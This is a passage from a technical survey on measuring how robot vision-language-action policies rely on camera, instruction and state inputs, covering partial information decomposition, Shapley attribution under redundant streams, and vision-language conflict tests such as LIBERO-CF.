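Imagine a policy that always picks up the white cup, whatever the instruction. The layout and the requested colour again vary at random.

| Target | Decomposition |
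|---|---|
| Direction in which the expert reaches | 1 bit of synergy between camera and instruction |
| Direction in which the policy reaches | 1 bit unique to the camera |
| Whether the policy succeeds | 1 bit unique to the instruction |

The first row describes what the task requires. The second describes what the policy does, and shows that it ignores language. In the third, language appears to be all that matters, because the run succeeds exactly when the operator asks for the white cup. Anyone who used unique information about success to measure reliance would wrongly conclude that the policy relies on language.

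Success also has little entropy when a policy is good. If 97% of runs succeed, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, and the estimate of how those bits divide among the streams depends on a small number of failures.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, compared the first two options by decomposing both the correct labels and classifiers' predictions. Predictions gave consistently higher values, perhaps because they are less noisy than labels. The unique information a classifier drew from a modality correlated at 0.8 with the accuracy it lost when that modality was missing. Some classifiers with little unique information also lost a lot of accuracy, and in this group the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not redundancy (0.01). This agrees with the formula for conditional information, under which removing a stream takes away $U_1 + S$ while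 the other stream still supplies $R$.

### When the scene gives away the instruction

Conditional information puts a limit on what an instruction can add to the images. Write $A$ for the action, $L$ for the instruction and $V$ for the images. Mutual information is symmetric, so instead of asking how much the instruction tells about the action, one can ask how much the action tells about the instruction:

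$$I(A;L \mid V) = H(L \mid V) - H(L \mid A,V) \le H(L \mid V)$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a choice among distinct instructions can't be negative. The left-hand side is also $U_L + S$, the instruction's unique information plus its synergy with the images. Therefore

$$U_L + S \le H(L \mid V)$$

If the scene nearly determines the instruction, $H(L \mid V)$ is close to zero, and so are $U_L$ and $S$. The instruction may still have a lot of mutual information with the action, but since $I(A;L) = R + U_L$, almost all of it is redundant.

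This limit can vary widely across LIBERO's suites. If the ten tasks in a suite are equally common and each has one fixed wording, the instruction's entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the opening image reveals almost nothing about the task and the limit is close to 3.32 bits. In the Long suite, eight of the nine scenes have one task each, and the ninth has two. The image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction only in that ninth scene, which accounts for two tasks in ten, so the limit is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ bits. These limits fit the earlier finding that replacing the instruction with a random sentence ruined π0.5's success on Goal but did much less damage on Long.

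On the Object suite, where each scene has only one task, the limit is zero. The random sentence could still do harm there, and did, because the limit covers only pairs of images and instructions like those in the data.

The bound holds for any target, including the policy's own action. If each scene has only one task, a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can produce the same actions and the same decomposition. Showing that a policy ignores language requires scenes where the instruction could change the action.

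The limit also tends to fall during a run. On the Goal suite, the opening image doesn't show whether the bowl belongs on the stove or on the plate. A few seconds into a demonstration, the arm is carrying the bowl towards the stove, so the task can be identified from the image. Averaging over every time step would therefore make the instruction seem less important than it was when the robot had to choose. Measuring $H(L \mid V)$ separately at each stage of the task would avoid this. If the data contain several phrasings of each task, $L$ should stand for the task and not for the exact words, or the choice of phrasing will raise the limit.

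### Three or more streams

For a robot with three input streams (a camera, an instruction and a state reading), the decomposition has 18 parts. One part, for example, is the information that the camera supplies by itself and that the instruction and state also supply, but only when combined. The mutual information between the target and each set of streams gives only seven equations for these 18 parts. Adding a second camera raises the totals to 166 parts and 15 equations.

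Having more parts also creates a contradiction. Lyu and colleagues review an example by Rauh and colleagues that can be put in terms of the cup task:

- The camera shows whether the white cup is on the left or right.
- The instruction asks for the white or the yellow cup.
- The state shows whether the gripper starts on the left or right, and in every demonstration it starts on the side of the requested cup.

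The layout and the colour are random, and any two of the three bits determine the third. So if the target is a full description of the task, consisting of all three bits, it has only 2 bits of entropy.

Any two streams are independent and together determine the target, so by a standard requirement they share no redundant information about it. The camera's bit is therefore available from the instruction and state together, but not from either alone. This puts 1 bit in the part "camera, or instruction and state together". By the same reasoning, the instruction and the state each put 1 bit in a separate part. The three parts total 3 bits, but the streams have only 2 bits of information about the target.

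Lyu and colleagues prove that no new rule for combining the parts can solve this problem under the standard requirements for redundancy. They construct a second system that must have the same 18 values but whose sources carry 3 bits about its target. No formula can recover the total from the parts, because the same values would have to give 2 bits in one system and 3 in the other. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) starts from the same kind of inconsistency.

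Engineers don't have to calculate the full set of parts. Lyu and colleagues define only the information unique to one source and the synergy among all of them, and drop the requirement that the parts add up to the total. Engineers can also combine streams, for example by comparing the instruction with all the sensors together. The result is coarser and no longer shows which information was redundant between a camera and the state.

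Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, hold the instruction fixed and decompose only what the sensors add. They worked with models that answer questions about videos with sound. For a robot, the corresponding equation would be

$$I(A;V,P \mid L) = U_V + U_P + R + S$$

where $P$ stands for proprioception. This suits a robot well, because the instruction specifies the task while the sensors describe the situation. It can't show how much the policy relies on the instruction, however, since every comparison keeps the instruction in place.

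### Estimating the parts from real inputs

With one-bit streams, an engineer can count how often each combination of values occurs. Counting doesn't work for camera images because no two are exactly alike, so estimators have to simplify the inputs first. Liang and colleagues developed two estimators that do this, both based on the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues.

CVX clusters the values of each stream, then finds the distribution in $\Delta_p$ that leaves the target most uncertain. This optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. CVX is practical when each stream and the target have up to about 100 possible values.

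BATCH works with continuous inputs, although the target must still have a limited set of values. It proceeds in these steps:

1. Train a separate classifier on each stream to predict the target.
2. Take a batch of examples and use two small neural networks to score every pairing of one example's first stream with another's second stream, for each possible target value.
3. Rescale the table of scores repeatedly until its totals agree with what the two classifiers predict.
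4. Adjust the two networks to increase the redundancy in the table, and repeat with new batches.
5. Calculate the four parts from the resulting distribution.

Errors can enter at several of these steps. A weak classifier misses information that its stream contains, the optimisation may stop early, and a batch contains only some of the possible combinations. Clustering can discard details that matter, such as a two-centimetre difference in a cup's position.

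Both methods gave the correct answers for one-bit problems, including the exclusive-or. They did much worse on artificial data with 50-dimensional hidden factors, where Liang and colleagues knew which factors produced the labels. The table gives the results in bits:

| What determined the label | True value | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant information only | $R = 0.58$ | $R = 0.16$, $S = 0.05$ | $R = 0.29$ |
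| Information unique to stream 1 only | $U_1 = 0.56$ | $U_1 = 0.16$, $S = 0.05$ | $U_1 = 0.30$ |
| Synergistic information only | $S = 0.56$ | $S = 0.14$, $R = 0.07$ | $S = 0.15$, $R = 0.11$ |

The largest estimate was always for the right kind of information, but BATCH's synergy estimate was only about a quarter of the true value, and it estimated some redundancy where there was none. This matters for robots because instructions that only make sense together with the scene supply synergistic information. A low synergy estimate might mean that a policy doesn't combine vision and language, or only that the estimator missed the synergy.

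How the inputs are divided into streams also affects the result. Liang and colleagues described the same points on a plane by horizontal and vertical position, and then by angle and distance from the centre. With angle and distance, redundancy was zero and the angle had no unique information, although the total information was unchanged. Something similar could happen in a robot if an engineer replaced a cup's position in the room with its position relative to the gripper, which would combine camera data with joint sensor readings.

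### From averages to single episodes

All four parts are averages over a dataset. A stream with 1 bit of unique information may have been useless in the run that failed. Pointwise information is the corresponding measure for a single case:

$$i(x;y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The average of pointwise mutual information over all cases is the mutual information, but its value in a single case can be negative. Suppose the correct reach is to the left in half of all episodes, but in only 10% of those whose opening image resembles the current one. If the correct reach this time was to the left, the image supplied $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The image was misleading in this case, although such images are informative on average.

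Splitting these individual values into redundant, unique and synergistic parts requires another definition. Fang and colleagues use BATCH to calculate a contribution from each training example, and these contributions average to the four overall parts. They describe the contributions as diagnostic signals and do not claim that these satisfy the axioms for a true pointwise decomposition. An example's contribution also depends on which other examples are in its batch, so they average it over 50 random batches.

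Fang and colleagues used the contributions to weight training examples. They gave more weight to examples where combining image and text seemed to offer a benefit that the model wasn't getting, and less to examples that it could answer from the text alone. Compared with equal weights, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, from 62.0 to 64.3 on a visual reasoning test, but lowered the score of Gemma3-12B from 56.2 to 54.3. Fang and colleagues suggest that the method helps only models that already combine the two streams to some extent.

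For a failed robot run, a pointwise value can show that an input was evidence for the wrong action, given the patterns in the dataset, but it can't show that a different input would have prevented the failure, because it is calculated without any intervention.

### Results from vision-language models

The tests closest to a robot policy used vision-language models, the kind of network VLAs build on. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to 26 models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the model's own answer as the target, whether or not it was correct.

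Redundancy and unique visual information were consistently small. Synergy took a larger share on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. Information unique to language took a larger share on Reefknot, about relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, about medical images. The table gives rank correlations across the models:

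| Questions | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and loss of accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues take the last column as support for their interpretation of synergy. The evidence is useful but not fully independent, because they calculate synergy partly from the model's answers with the image hidden.

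Xiu and colleagues hide a stream by replacing its internal representation with random noise of typical size, so the choice of replacement rule affects these results too. A true prediction from text alone would average over all the images that might accompany the text, and the model's answer to text plus noise may be quite different. They acknowledge that their single-stream predictions are approximate and that the results are correlational.

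Fang and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in 20 vision-language models. They tested the models that also process sound on questions designed to require both sound and picture. Synergy between the two was 0.21 to 0.32 bits, compared with 1.25 to 1.42 bits unique to the picture. Giving these models the wrong video also did more harm than giving them the wrong sound.

Xiu and colleagues found that synergy rose sharply at the last layer in models including LLaVA-1.5-7B. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports a very different result for the same model. About 82% of the information at the last layer was unique to language, and the paper's table lists synergy as 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or 5.7%.

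The two teams used different questions, estimators and definitions (Wu and colleagues used $I_{\min}$). They also meant different things by "language". For Wu and colleagues, it was the network's activity at the positions of the question's words, taken layer by layer. By the last layer, those positions can also contain information from the image, much as π0.5's image positions seem to contain information from the instruction. "Unique to language" then describes where the information is in the network, not which input it came from.

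Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the network translates visual evidence into its representation of the text. To test this, they blocked the route from image to question in LLaVA-1.6-7B. On questions about relations between objects, information unique to vision rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, as they had predicted. But information unique to language also rose, from 21.48 to 23.14 bits, although the block should have kept visual evidence out of the text representation. They attribute this increase to the network compensating for the blocked route, but their measurements don't establish that.

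The totals are hard to interpret. A discrete target would need about five million equally likely values to have 22.28 bits of entropy, far more than these questions have plausible answers. The main text describes the target as a discrete label, but the appendix describes it as the continuous score of the correct answer, which the number of plausible answers doesn't limit in this way. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and trust the ranking of the parts more.

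The closest robotic example is a perception task, in which Liang and colleagues estimated the position of a puck pushed by a simulated arm. They had 1,000 recorded runs with camera images, force and contact readings, and the position of the end of the arm. BATCH attributed 1.79 bits uniquely to the images. This was the largest part, consistent with the images being the best single predictor. The other input had little unique information but a lot of redundancy with the images. CVX underestimated both the unique visual information and the redundancy because clustering lost too much detail from the time series of sensor readings. The decomposition describes how well the sensors locate the puck, and no policy was using them to choose actions.

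A search of the arXiv preprint server in October 2026 found no full decomposition of a robot policy running in closed loop, although a single search could easily miss one. Such a study would need to sort continuous actions into bins, and the bin width would affect the number of bits. It would also need many separate runs, since 250 consecutive steps of one run are far from 250 independent examples. The policy's earlier actions also help to produce its later images and joint readings, so a strong link between the state and the next action might only mean that the arm was continuing a movement already begun.

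## What the scores mean when streams carry the same information

Redundancy between streams affects every method described so far, as a small example shows. A robot faces a white cup, a yellow cup and a plate, and the operator asks for one of the cups. Let $L$ be the colour named in the instruction and $V$ the colour of the plate, a visual cue. The right action is always to pick up the cup that $L$ names, but $V$ equals $L$ in every training demonstration, so either stream is enough to identify the right cup.

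At least three policies could come out of this training:

- The cue policy picks the cup that matches the plate.
- The instruction policy picks the cup that the instruction names.
- The fallback policy picks the cup that matches the plate, but follows the instruction if the cue is blank.

A tester blanks the cue by painting the plate grey in the camera image, which leaves both cups visible. A policy without the input it needs picks a cup at random and succeeds half the time.

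### The same example under each method

The table gives success rates and losses as fractions, so a loss of 0.5 means 50 percentage points.

| | Cue policy | Instruction policy | Fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on normal runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information about the action | 1 redundant bit | 1 redundant bit | 1 redundant bit |
| Loss with a blank cue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with a blank instruction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
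| Shapley shares with blanks (cue, instruction) | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Loss with a cue from another run | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss with an instruction from another run | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Success when the plate has the wrong colour | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three policies have the same information decomposition, in which the whole bit is redundant, as it was for the two cameras that showed the same cup. The decomposition is the same whether the target is the expert's action or the policy's own, because the two actions are identical on normal runs.

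Blanking does separate the policies. The fallback policy loses nothing from either blank, because it can use the other stream. Write $v(S)$ for the success rate when the streams in $S$ are real and the others are blank. For the fallback policy, $v$ is 0.5 with both streams blank and 1 in every other case, so the cue's Shapley value is

$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

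and the instruction's is the same.

If the cue is instead taken from another run, the plate has the wrong colour half the time but is never grey. The fallback policy therefore never uses the instruction and loses 0.5, the same as the cue policy. In Suh and colleagues' robots, proprioception similarly compensated for black images but mostly not for frozen ones.

Gradients also fail to distinguish the fallback policy from the cue policy. Near a normal input, the fallback policy's choice varies with the plate's colour and not with the instruction, so gradients assign all the influence to the colour. An attention knockout would reveal the fallback only if the network responded to a blocked attention route as it does to a grey plate.

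If the plate has the wrong colour, the cue policy and the fallback policy both fail every time. Vision caused the fallback policy's failures, since a plate of the right colour would have prevented them, yet blanking the cue on normal runs didn't reduce that policy's success rate. A stream can therefore cause a failure even if its leave-one-out score on successful runs is zero.

The same measurements are more informative on the failing input. When the plate's colour is wrong, the fallback policy succeeds half the time with both streams blank and every time with only the instruction. It always fails when the plate is visible, with or without the instruction. The cue's Shapley value is −0.75 and the instruction's is 0.25.

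### What normal runs cannot show

The identical decompositions follow from a general limit. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of inputs on normal runs, and let two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose the same action whenever $p(x) > 0$. Recorded pairs of inputs and actions then have the same distribution under both policies, and so does any statistic

$$T\big((x_1, a_1), \ldots, (x_n, a_n)\big)$$

that an engineer calculates from them. The limit also holds in closed loop. The same first action leads to the same distribution of second inputs, which leads to the same second action, and so on to the end of the run. More recordings make the estimate of $T$ more precise but can't make it differ between the two policies.

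Even in this example, a perfect record on normal runs doesn't determine how a policy responds to other inputs. Each of the two streams can be white, yellow or blank, which makes nine combinations, and normal runs contain only two of them. A deterministic policy can choose either cup for each of the other seven, so $2^7 = 128$ policies have the same perfect record.

The limit strictly applies only to inputs that never occur. If the plate had the wrong colour in 1% of normal runs, the instruction policy would succeed in all runs and the cue policy in 99%. But a sample of 100 runs would have a 37% chance of containing no mismatched runs, so an engineer would do better to look for those runs than to compare overall success rates.

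Methods that change an input or look inside the network can get past the limit. Even a gradient at a normal input can, because it depends on how the policy responds to slightly different inputs that may never occur. But these methods give a useful answer only if the intervention produces inputs on which the policies differ. Borrowing a cue, for example, never produces the grey plate that distinguishes the fallback policy from the cue policy.

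### Conditioning on the data or intervening on the input

Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have argued for years about a closely related problem. To find the value of a coalition $S$, they have to average over the missing inputs, and they can do it in two ways. If $f$ is the model's output and $\bar{S}$ the set of missing inputs, the conditional and interventional values are

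$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

The conditional value averages only over cases in the data that match the known inputs. The interventional value keeps the known inputs and fills in the rest from other cases, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

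Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example that matches the cue policy exactly. Two binary inputs are always equal, and the output copies one of them. Let an output of 1 mean the yellow cup, and take a run with a yellow plate and the instruction "yellow":

| Known inputs | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
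| Cue | 1 | 1 |
| Instruction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shares (cue, instruction) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

The conditional value for the instruction alone is 1 because every run with the instruction "yellow" also had a yellow plate. The instruction therefore gets half the credit in a policy that never uses it. All three policies get the same conditional shares because they choose the same cup on every normal input. If the value were success instead of the output, every conditional share would be zero, because all normal runs succeed, leaving no difference to divide.

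Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional value is the right one. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers fed into the model. The numbers cause the output, however the real features affect one another, so measuring an input's effect means changing its number and leaving the others alone. This fits a robot test well, because painting the plate grey in the image doesn't alter the plate on the table. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) states the same intuition as an axiom that an input the model doesn't use must get a value of zero.

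The undeserved credit depends on how closely the streams agree. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), a hidden common cause sets two inputs. The first always matches the cause, and the second matches it with probability $p$. If the cause is a demonstrator's plan, the first input is the plate and the second is the instruction, then the instruction's conditional share under the cue policy is $(p - 0.5)/2$ on a run where the two agree. That share is 0.25 for perfect agreement, 0.2 for 90% agreement and zero for independent streams.

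Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both kinds of value for different purposes. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that didn't use body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional method gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model used, such as waist circumference. Crediting an unused input would be an error in a description of the model, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a sensitive attribute indirectly.

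They also ran a test for each purpose. In one, loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average, and following the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional share is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. In the other test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model used only some of the genes in each correlated group.

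*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also recommends interventional values, which it calls marginal, for debugging a model. By this reasoning, an engineer repairing a particular robot policy needs interventional values. Conditional values would suit the choice of sensors for the next robot, because they show which streams carry the information.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values as a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how every set of inputs relates to the others, which takes $2^d$ distributions for $d$ inputs. Interventional values have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as ablation does. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that discriminated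 illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs a popular Shapley tool generates, so the tool's scores made them look fair.

The objection to unfamiliar inputs is strong for explanations of a normal run but weaker for explanations of a failure, because the robot may have failed on an unfamiliar combination, such as a yellow plate and a request for the white cup. In that case, the policy's response to that combination is what needs explaining, though its response to a grey plate may still be irrelevant.

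Blanking can also produce the same shares as the conditional method. Both give 0.25 for each stream with the fallback policy, because it makes the best possible choice with whatever inputs remain. Randomly hiding streams during training pushes a policy towards this behaviour. Blanking scores for such a policy reflect where the information is in the data, and are less useful for finding which stream the policy uses when all are present.

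### Adding a second camera

Shapley shares also depend on how many streams the engineer counts. Suppose the robot has a second camera that shows the same plate, and the fallback policy uses the instruction only when both views are blank. The robot picks the same cup as before on every run, but the shares change.

The success rate is still 0.5 with every stream blank and 1 with any real stream, so the first stream restored in each order gets the full 0.5 increase. Each of the three streams comes first in a third of the orders, so its share is one sixth. Vision's total rises from 0.25 to one third, while the instruction's share falls from 0.25 to one sixth.

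| Cameras showing the plate | Each camera | Vision in total | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas for a duplicated input. Let $A$ be the instruction, let $B$ and $C$ be the two cameras, and let $\Delta(i, S)$ be what stream $i$ adds to the set $S$. Then

$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A, BC)$$
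$$\phi(B) = \phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta(B, A)$$

Without the second camera, both weights in each formula are one half. In the fallback policy, a stream adds 0.5 when it joins the empty set and nothing when it joins any other set, which gives the sixths in the table. Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors checking effectively the same model for fairness could therefore get different figures if only one of them lists a duplicate of a sensitive feature separately.

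Vision's total changes only because vision overlaps with the instruction. In the cue policy, two cameras would get 0.25 each and the instruction would get 0, so vision's total would stay at 0.5.

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, saw a similar effect in a small experiment. They trained one neural network on two informative features and another on the same features plus two redundant and two irrelevant ones. Summing the parts of the second network's explanation didn't recover the original scores. Some of the discrepancy may reflect a real difference between the networks, because the second could have learned to use the redundant features.

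Kumar and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Frye and colleagues that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so an input that merely copies an earlier one scores zero. If an assistant reads the instruction and then sets out a matching plate, the instruction always comes first. For the fallback policy, the instruction then gets the full 0.5 and the plate gets zero, although this policy looks at the plate on every normal run. The remedy correctly identifies where the information came from, but to make a repair the engineer needs to know which input the policy used.

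### Is equal sharing a mistake?

Equal shares are reasonable for the fallback policy. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the symmetry property as fair treatment of the inputs. The cue and the instruction are interchangeable in this policy when streams are only replaced with blanks, so the measurements give no reason to score one higher. The policy treats the two streams differently only when they disagree, and no combination of real and blank streams makes them disagree.

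A more practical problem is that equal shares can come from opposite kinds of behaviour. A two-stream policy might match the plate when both streams are present and guess when either is blank. Its success rate would be 1 with both streams and 0.5 otherwise, so each stream's Shapley share would be 0.25, the same as for the fallback policy, which needs only one of the streams. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are zero. Each input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

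Two proposals change how the marginal contributions are combined. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, start from the fact that a Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size. They allow the weights to differ:

$$\phi_w(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\Delta_j(i)$$

Here $\Delta_j(i)$ is the average gain when input $i$ joins $j - 1$ others, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. Equal weights give the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on $\Delta_d$ gives leave-one-out. The method uses the weights that score best on a measure the user specifies, such as how quickly the top-ranked inputs recover the model's prediction.

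Kwon and Zou show that Shapley rankings get worse as inputs become more correlated. In a test with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the total recovery error was 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for their method. They chose their method's weights to reduce this same error, so some improvement was expected, but cutting the error by about half is still a large gain.

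Reweighting can't give the two streams of the fallback policy different scores. Both have $\Delta_1 = 0.5$ and $\Delta_2 = 0$, so both score $0.5\,w_1$. Kwon and Zou drop the requirement that shares add up to the total but keep symmetry.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) selects features by their smallest contribution instead of their average contribution, because the average assigns credit to features that a model could do without. In one example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Only $X_3$ is needed for prediction, but the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identify $X_3$.

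For the fallback policy, the smallest contribution of each stream is zero, so MinShap labels both as redundant. Each label is correct on its own because the policy needs only one of the two streams, but removing both would leave the robot guessing. Zheng and Raskutti assume that there is a single smallest set of sufficient features, and this policy has two.

They also assume what they call null monotonicity, meaning that a feature which adds nothing to some set adds nothing to any larger set. Under that condition, the smallest contribution is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero. MinShap's advantage over leave-one-out is that its selections are more stable. In four simulated problems, the overlap between the features selected in different repetitions (where 1 means identical selections) was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for a standard leave-one-out method.

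Robot policies can easily violate null monotonicity. In the invented cup task from the earlier Shapley calculation, the instruction added nothing on its own but added 42 points once the camera was working. Its smallest contribution is zero, so MinShap would label it redundant, even though removing it from the full set lowers the result by 42 points.

### What can still be reported

Some results remain valid when streams carry the same information because they don't require dividing shared credit between individual streams. The table gives these results for the cup example, with blanks replacing the original inputs.

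| Policy | Loss with both streams blank | Interaction | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.5 | 0 | {cue} |
| Instruction | 0.5 | 0 | {instruction} |
| Fallback | 0.5 | −0.5 | {cue}, {instruction} |
| Two-stream | 0.5 | +0.5 | {cue, instruction} |

A group score is the loss of success when all the streams that carry the same information are missing together. In the fallback policy, success doesn't change when either stream is missing alone but drops by 0.5 when both are missing, so the policy needs at least one of them. Treating all cameras as one player also removes the effect of the duplicated camera and returns vision's share to 0.25. The engineer has to choose the groups before seeing the scores, for example by grouping the inputs that a single repair would affect. With real images, the group loss also includes the effect of losing everything else the camera shows,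 such as where the cups are.

The interaction term, which Kim and Park used to find redundant blocks, separates the fallback policy from the two-stream policy. With only two streams, it is

$$I = v(\{V, L\}) - v(\{V\}) - v(\{L\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for the fallback policy and $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5$ for the two-stream policy. The two policies have identical Shapley shares, so reporting the interaction as well distinguishes them.

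A set of streams is sufficient if success stays above a chosen level when all the other streams are replaced. It is minimal if removing any stream from it brings success below that level. A list of the minimal sets shows redundancy directly. For the fallback policy, the list would show that either the plate or the instruction is enough.

Which sets of streams are sufficient depends on the required success rate. In the invented cup task, the policy succeeded in 84% of runs with the camera and the instruction, and in 90% with all three streams. The camera and the instruction are therefore sufficient if the required rate is 80%, but not if it is 85%. Testing all 16 combinations of four streams 50 times each takes 800 runs. With 50 runs, a measured rate of 84% is compatible with true rates from about 71% to 92%, so sets that score close to the required rate need more runs.

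Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a stricter definition for classifiers, in which a set of features is sufficient for a prediction only if fixing those features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. By this standard, the plate's colour is sufficient for the fallback policy's choice of cup, but the instruction isn't, because a plate of the wrong colour would override it. The stricter definition therefore shows the difference that blanking misses. Nobody can check every possible image, so a claim of sufficiency for a robot has to list the replacements the tester tried.

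One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has the same logic as the fallback policy. Its output is

$$\kappa = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$$

In the cup task, $x_1$ is 1 if the plate's colour is visible, $x_2$ is 1 if the plate is yellow, $x_3$ is 1 if the instruction asks for yellow, and $\kappa$ is 1 if the robot picks the yellow cup. Suppose the plate is visible and white, and the operator asks for yellow. The robot picks the white cup, and the only smallest sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. The instruction is not in that set, yet its Shapley value is 1/8 when all input combinations are equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva found other cases in which an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one.

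They also define the reverse set, a smallest group of features that can change the prediction if they are free to vary. In the run with the white plate, these sets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. Either hiding the plate's colour or replacing the plate with a yellow one would make the robot pick the yellow cup, while changing the instruction would make no difference.

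## Telling vision from language by making them disagree

Blanking can't show whether the fallback policy follows the plate or the instruction. That requires runs in which the plate and the instruction indicate different cups, which a conflict test creates. The tester keeps a scene familiar from training, gives an instruction for a different task that is also possible there, and records which task the robot attempts.

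### What the test records

Suppose every demonstration with a certain arrangement of cups ended with the white cup on the plate. The tester sets up the same arrangement and asks for the yellow cup. The first cup the gripper closes on puts each run in one of three groups, whose shares add up to one:

$$F + B + N = 1$$

$F$ is the share of runs in which the robot goes for the yellow cup, as instructed. $B$ is the share in which it goes for the white cup, as it usually does in that scene, and $N$ is the share in which it does neither. Researchers usually take a high $B$ to mean that vision overrode language. A high $N$ is harder to interpret, because the robot may be confused or may never have learned to pick up the yellow cup.

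The new instruction is ordinary text that the policy may know from other scenes, so unfamiliar input affects the result less than it would with a blank instruction, although the combination of scene and instruction is still new. Scoring the choice of object separately from task success also matters, because a robot that reaches for the yellow cup as instructed and then drops it has still followed the instruction.

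### The familiar task usually wins

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how VLAs cope with altered LIBERO tasks. In an early test of this kind, it replaced instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", when both items were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Its 50 tasks use LIBERO's scenes but ask for objects that used to be background, for different target objects, for longer tasks with new targets, or for objects absent from the LIBERO training data. They ran each task 50 times and counted how often the gripper touched the named object and the familiar task's object. A run can count for both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The table shows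 the averages alongside the same policies' success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks with an empty instruction.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks, empty instruction | Touches named object | Touches familiar object | Completes named task | Completes familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

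π0 and π0.5 go for a newly named object about equally often, even though π0 appears to depend on language far more when the only test is an empty instruction. The two results can differ because a policy can need an instruction in order to act and still not follow it.

To find out how much the familiar object contributed, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes of one suite. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of the increase in contact may come from having fewer objects to touch, but the rise in success shows that the policies could do many of these tasks and had been doing something else when the familiar object was present. The remaining failures have other causes. Without the familiar object, π0 touched the named object in 92.7% of runs but completed the task in only 51.1%.

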